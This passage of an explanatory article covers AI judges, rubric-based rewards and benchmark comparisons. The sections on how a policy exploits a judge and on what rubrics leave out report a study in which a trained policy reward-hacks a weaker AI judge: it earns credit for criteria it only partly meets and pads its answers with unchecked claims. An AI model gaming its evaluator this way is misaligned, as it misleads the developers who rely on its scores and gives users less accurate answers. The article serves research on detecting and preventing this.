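J1-Llama was about seven points better than the earlier scalar model at detecting small errors and two points better at predicting people's choices, but ten points worse on JudgeBench. Skywork's small scalar model beat both on all three tests. The models differ in their training data and base models, and the team was evaluating its own work, so the table can't isolate the effect of reasoning. It suggests that better data can matter more than the form of the reward model.

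Clearer evidence comes from a single model given different amounts of reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 74.8% on JudgeBench at its lowest reasoning setting, 81.9% at the middle one and 86.2% at the highest. Reasoning helps a judge more with conclusions it can work out than with facts it doesn't have. At the highest setting, o3-mini scored well above Skywork's best scalar model on logical reasoning (89.8% compared with 78.6%) but well below it on knowledge (67.5% compared with 79.9%).

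Written criteria have also produced gains over some scalar models. LMUnit, which checks answers against written tests, scored 82.1% on RewardBench 2, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier scalar model in Skywork's comparison and 84.1% for Skywork's own scalar model. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may have changed the order.

### How a policy exploits a judge

A policy can learn to exploit an AI judge, just as it can exploit a reward model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with rubrics. One AI judge supplied the reward, and three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked its verdicts.

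At regular points in training, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited to the policy and calculated the share that all three stronger judges rejected.

| Training judge | Rejected credits, medicine | Rejected credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

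When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, as it was for Gunjal and colleagues, the reward kept rising after the stronger judges' scores had levelled off. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the better judge, the score was still improving at the end of training. In medicine, larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited GPT-4o-mini to about the same extent.

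In about a third of the 53,447 mistakes, the judge gave credit for a criterion with two or more requirements when the answer met only one. If the ibuprofen rubric asked for the symptoms of bleeding and where to get urgent help, an answer with only the symptoms might pass. In other cases the judge inferred a claim that the answer never made, or accepted a statement that was merely on the same general topic as the criterion. The better judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. Splitting long criteria into single requirements might prevent many of these mistakes, but it would make rubrics longer and judging more expensive.

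### What rubrics leave out

Even a perfect judge would score an answer only on the criteria in the rubric. Suppose an answer to the ibuprofen question meets all four criteria in the earlier example but wrongly adds that a single tablet is always harmless. It would still score 1.0, because no criterion covers that claim.

Mahmoud and colleagues found signs of this problem even when they trained with the better judge. Strong AI judges that used the rubrics preferred the trained policy's answers, but those without the rubrics preferred the original model's. The policy's answers had become more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. Most of the gains were on criteria that reward an answer for including something, and none of the criteria in the data had a negative weight. Adding claims could therefore earn points, and false or irrelevant claims often lost none. The researchers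 call this explanation a hypothesis because their evidence for it is correlational. The judges without rubrics were also language models, and their preferences may have been mistaken too.

Such a gap is easier to repair in a rubric than in a reward model, once someone has noticed it. A developer can add a criterion that penalises false reassurance, whereas a reward model's preference for length is hidden among billions of numbers. But the policy will produce new gaps as it changes. Mahmoud and colleagues cite research which finds that rubrics written before training can miss failures that emerge during it. Rubrics therefore need to be revised as the policy improves, for the same reason that reward models need new comparisons.

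### Checking the judge

AI judges do fairly well on narrow questions. The three strong judges that Mahmoud and colleagues used in medicine and science scored between 79.4 and 81.3 for agreement with human graders, where 100 is perfect agreement. This measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to criteria that answers meet and criteria they miss. The scores are within the range that other studies report for agreement between human graders. Deciding whether an answer names the symptoms of bleeding is much easier than deciding which of two answers is more helpful. On the subjective pairs in Skywork's data, language models alone matched the human-checked labels only 63% of the time.

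Using judges from three companies reduces the influence of any one model's bias, but it can't reveal a mistake that all three share. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no other judge. They show the policy the rubric, collect its answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. As the policy learns the rubric's criteria, this likelihood gets closer to the likelihood with the rubric. Across four training runs, the measure's correlation with the stronger judges' scores was 0.91 to 0.97. Developers can use it to see when training has stopped being useful, but not to check whether the rubric describes a good answer.

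Human judgement is still necessary for that. Singh considers rubrics a promising way to get more out of human feedback, but she warns that they are not easy to elicit from people and that researchers still have to establish whether language models can stand in for people. Comparisons can help with both problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) refers to several methods that derive rubrics from pairwise comparisons, and developers can test an AI judge by checking its verdicts against people's choices.

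Testing a judge takes far fewer human comparisons than training a reward model. If a judge agrees with people about 75% of the time, roughly 800 comparisons are enough to estimate that rate to within three percentage points. Testing it separately on 100 kinds of request would take 80,000 comparisons, while training took 890,000 in the earlier illustration. At the time and pay assumed earlier, the 80,000 would cost about $133,000. Developers would have to repeat some of these tests as the policy's answers change, and the results would be only as reliable as the people who made the comparisons.
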